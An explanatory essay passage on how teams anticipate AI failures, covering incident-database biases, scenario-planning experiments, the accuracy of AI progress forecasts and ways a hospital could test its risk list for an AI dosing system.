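Developers seem to give far too little attention to how people might deliberately misuse their models, and many give little thought to any kind of risk. About 64,000 model descriptions included a section on risks, but about 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left the template's instructions in place.

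But a category's share shows how much attention it gets, not whether anyone foresaw a particular incident. The share also depends on how incidents are counted. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that there is no agreed rule on whether a repeated failure is one incident or many, so a database that counts every deepfake scam separately will make fraud look more common. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias among the main weaknesses of such databases. Slow harms to society rarely make headlines, which may explain part of the gap between researchers and the news. A low share of past incidents is also no reason to leave an outlier event off the list.

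### Does scenario work improve decisions?

A better list is useful only if it changes what people do. In an experiment Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013, scenario planning made people less likely to be swayed by how a choice was worded and improved their decisions by the study's own measure.

In field experiments published in 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked experts to judge long-term investments in transport. After considering one scenario, the experts tended to favour investments that would be useful in it and turn against those that wouldn't. After considering several scenarios, they preferred more flexible options. Supporters of scenario planning often promise that it will make people less confident in their judgement, but the experts' confidence did not consistently fall.

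Both results are a reason to use several scenarios. If one vivid story can shift an expert's view of an investment, another can probably shift a hospital board's view of a safeguard. Neither study could show whether the decisions turned out well, because finding out could take decades for a port or a railway. The premortem experiments have the same limitation, since they measured people's confidence and the quality of the risks they listed.

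Goodwin and Wright end their review of forecasting methods with two remedies for rare events. An organisation can protect itself against the bad ones, or it can get people to challenge their own thinking. They suggest adding a devil's advocate and structured debate to scenario planning, but they had not tested this.

### How good are experts at anticipating AI?

A plan usually has to last a few years, so the AI specialists on a team must judge what AI will be able to do in that time. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts from several groups against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world politics, and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically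 took six to 18 months. Todd's own March 2025 projections for the end of 2026, which assumed existing trends would continue, also underestimated progress.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This fits the pattern that Todd found, though one surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated.

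Other forecasting records are better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. For FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The big exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. That error matters to a risk team because better hacking tools directly increase the harm attackers can do.

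Some forecasters have also expected too much. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. Both work for the organisation that published the scenario. The annual State of AI Report also grades its own predictions, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025.

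Predicting what AI can do is different from predicting what will happen when people use it. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who expected AI to improve rapidly were clearly right, but that it has not yet transformed daily life as some expected. The article is an opinion piece about the economy, and large effects may take longer to appear.

A more specific example is AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that radiologists would stop reading scans within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation of why this didn't happen. Hospitals responded to cheaper scan readings by doing more scans. Hinton also didn't know what else radiologists do, and had based the prediction on a former student who only interpreted scans. A working radiologist could have corrected the second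 mistake in a few minutes, which is a good reason to have domain experts on the team.

### When a wrong forecast changes the harm

A team planning for consequences still needs forecasts of AI progress, because people use better AI more often and check it less, and both affect how much harm a failure does.

The hospital's original estimate of 91 wrong doses assumed 1,300 orders a day, with pharmacists reviewing all of them. Suppose the AI improves faster than the team expected. Two years later, the hospital uses it for 2,600 orders a day and pharmacists review only half. If they still catch 75% of the errors they could see, they now catch 37.5% of all errors. The same faulty update would then lead to

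2,600 × 0.02 × 0.625 × 14 = 455 wrong doses

which is five times the original estimate. The fallback would be in trouble as well, because working out 2,600 doses by hand takes 260 pharmacist-hours a day and the hospital has 100.

Expecting too much progress is also expensive. A hospital that expected its AI to be prescribing without a doctor by now might have spent its budget preparing for a failure that can't yet happen there. The simplest precaution is to write the assumptions beside each estimate and recalculate when one of them changes. The hospital can do this without forecasting AI progress, because it can observe changes such as pharmacists no longer reviewing half the orders.

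### Why nobody can fully validate a plan

Outlier events are too rare to test a plan fairly. Suppose a team prepares for ten independent failures, each with a 1% chance of happening in a given year. The chance that none of them happens in ten years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each failure were twice as likely, the chance of seeing none would still be about 13%. A decade without failures would therefore be weak evidence of the plan's quality. Goodwin and Wright likewise note that forecasters' calibration on rare events is hard to measure because so few occur. Incident records can't fill the gap because, as Aliman and colleagues note, some failures go unreported and others unnoticed.

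Successful prevention is also hard to see. If the hospital adds a fixed table of maximum doses and no patient gets an overdose for five years, the table may have prevented a disaster, or there may never have been a fault for it to catch. The hospital can learn something by recording every order the table blocks. It has no such record for a safeguard that removes the cause, such as cancelling a risky update. Potts and colleagues add that even if safety improves after a hazard analysis, it would be difficult to separate the effect of the analysis from the effects of everything else that changed.

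Hindsight makes it harder to judge a list fairly. Once an empty warning list has harmed a patient, it will seem obvious that the team should have anticipated the problem. Hindsight can also make an analysis look better than it was, as it may have done in the Google pilot that Mylius describes.

Vague entries create a similar problem. Rao and colleagues found that some developers had listed risks such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion". Almost any future incident would match one of these entries, but nobody could use them to prepare. A fair test would credit only entries specific enough to have changed what somebody did.

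Finally, the system may change between the analysis and the failure. If the supplier has replaced the model three times since the hospital's workshop, a new kind of error may show that the hospital should have held another workshop, but it doesn't show that the first one was poor.

### Checks that a team can do

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they give a team more to learn from. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a pilot in which staff reported incidents and near misses. Two safety officers dealt with each problem, and a third checked whether the failure was already on the department's list. A hospital could do the same for its AI and track the share of near misses that were already on its list. If that share fell from 65% to 40% in a year, the list would probably be out of date. This measure depends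 on staff agreeing about what a near miss is and being willing to report one. In the radiotherapy pilot, physicists and radiographers reported all 38 incidents, and no doctor reported one directly.

Planted faults allow a more controlled test. An outside engineer could put 20 faults into a test copy of the dosing software without telling the risk team what they are. If the team's list already includes 14 of them, it covers 70%, but with only 20 faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. The hospital could also use the same faults in drills to see whether staff notice the problem and whether the fallback works, which a tabletop exercise can't show. But the engineer can only plant faults that somebody has thought of, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the hospital is prepared for a new one.

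A blind comparison of teams would help separate the effect of the technique from the effect of the people. The hospital could have two teams use FMEA and two use STPA, all with the same documents and amount of time. Someone who doesn't know which team wrote which list would then match entries across the lists. If the two STPA lists are no more alike than an STPA list and an FMEA list, the choice of people probably matters more than the choice of technique.

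Khastgir and colleagues consider even a second team impractical for carmakers, which face tight deadlines and budgets. A second team may be more realistic for a hospital. Gilmore and Rowbottom's whole analysis took about 30 hours of staff time, so having different people repeat it would take less than one person's working week.

Teams can also score their conditional estimates, as long as they write them down beforehand. Suppose one pharmacist is 90% sure that staff would take between 4 and 60 hours to notice a silent fault, and another is 90% sure that it would take between 6 and 14. A standard score for such ranges, in which lower is better, is

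score = width of the range + 20 × distance from the range to the true value

Each pharmacist's score is the width of their range plus 20 times the distance between the range and the true value, which is zero if the value falls inside the range. The 20 is 2 divided by the 10% chance of being wrong that each pharmacist allowed. If staff take 10 hours to notice a planted fault, the first pharmacist scores 56 and the second scores 8. If they take 20 hours, the first still scores 56, but the second scores 8 + 20 × 6 = 128. Lower scores are better, so the second pharmacist's narrower range does better in the first case and worse in the second.

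The hospital can learn little about either pharmacist from one drill, but a year of drills and ordinary outages might show that one of them is usually overconfident. The hospital could then widen that pharmacist's ranges for the failures it can't rehearse, though people may be even more overconfident about disasters than about drills.
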